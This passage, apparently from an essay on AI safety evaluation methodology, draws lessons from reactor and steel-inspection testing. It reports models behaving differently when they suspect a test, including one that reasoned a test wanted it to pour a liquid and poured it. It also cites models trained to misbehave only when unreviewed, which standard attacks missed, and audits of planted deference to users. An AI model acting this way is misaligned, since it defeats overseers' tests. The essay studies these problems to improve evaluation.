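Suspecting a test can have a large effect on a model's score. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. If the suspicion caused the whole difference, a model that never suspected a test would score 39%, one that suspected it in a fifth of episodes would score 36%, and one that suspected it in four-fifths would score 27%. But the dangers may have been more obvious in the episodes where the model suspected a test. Suspicion can also make a model act less safely. In one episode, a model wrote that refusing might be the correct answer,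 decided that the test was probably designed for it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

A standard problem can't prevent a model from recognizing a test, but it can measure how much recognition affects the results. If the reference result comes from real use, teams whose tests the model recognizes will tend to miss it, and the size of their error is useful information. In Williams and colleagues' work, real conversations prompted about as much suspicion of testing as ordinary use did. A host that plants a property in a model can include the recognition problem on purpose. Kane and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish those models from harmless ones.

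### Tasks that are familiar, secret or dangerous

If a model saw some of the tasks during training, its score measures memory as well as ability. A model that has memorised 20 of 100 tasks and can solve 40% of the rest will score 52%. New tasks avoid this problem, but only for one round, because the host has to publish enough about them in the open phase for others to learn from the errors. The host can keep half the tasks back for the next round. A planted property is less vulnerable to this problem because the host adds it after the model's main training.

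Secrecy is a harder problem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the developer needs to protect its model and the evaluator its tests, and finds that current arrangements protect the evaluator poorly. If a developer sees the tests, it can train the next model to pass them. The neutral host could hold both the model and the tests, but if every team had to work through the host's software, their results would be less independent, as with the shared plant file in ISP-20.

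For subjects such as biological weapons, the host can use harmless stand-ins and publish the teams' errors but not the tasks. Outsiders then have to trust the host more, which is a reason to let a second institute with the necessary clearance inspect everything.

### No conservation law for behaviour

The last objection is that reactor analysts can rely on physical laws. Mass and energy balances hold in both a test tube and a power station, so at least some of an analyst's equations still apply when moving from one to the other. No comparable law connects a model's behaviour in 200 test tasks with its behaviour among millions of users. Open Philanthropy makes the related point that limited understanding of how models work makes it difficult to interpret current evaluations and predict future ones.

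Reactor codes also depend on empirical formulas that can fail outside their range, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. But a reactor analyst who gets the break flow wrong can still notice that the amounts of water don't balance, while an AI evaluator usually has no such check.

Claims based on an exercise should be narrow. An exercise can show that a team's method was within 5 points on one type of task, for one family of models, under stated conditions. Repeating it on smaller and larger models would show whether the error stays about the same, as counterpart tests do for reactor codes. Even then, the results would not support a general statement that a model is safe. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) offers a framework for the related problem of restricting safety claims when a model is known to behave differently in tests and in use.

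### When different methods are worth more than uniform ones

Uniform methods are better for comparing models or languages, or for tracking one model over time. A harness that scores models 5 points too low will still rank two models correctly if the error is the same for both.

When the goal is to find out whether a danger exists or how large it could be, it is better for teams to use different methods. If each method misses 40% of hidden faults, three methods with unrelated weaknesses will all miss the same fault only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, while three teams using the same method may still miss 40%.

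In the PISC II steel inspection trials, probes at 45 and 70 degrees were good at finding different defects. In a later American trial, the NRC found that the teams' performance varied greatly and that combining several techniques would improve some examinations. AuditBench shows the same pattern in AI models. An agent using ordinary chat detected a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it also had summaries from a separate testing tool, it detected the deference in 41 attempts but the concern for animals in only 37.

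The teams' methods have to differ in how they detect a behaviour as well as in how they elicit it. Four teams that use different prompts but the same AI grader have four chances to elicit a behaviour and only one to notice it. Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of three methods independently flags 10% of sound models by mistake, 27% of sound models will be flagged at least once. Someone has to follow up these flags, and merely averaging the teams' results adds little, as the mean of 39% in the invented example shows.

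If there is only enough money for two teams, the second should use its own harness to test whether a danger exists, but the first team's harness to test which of two models is safer.
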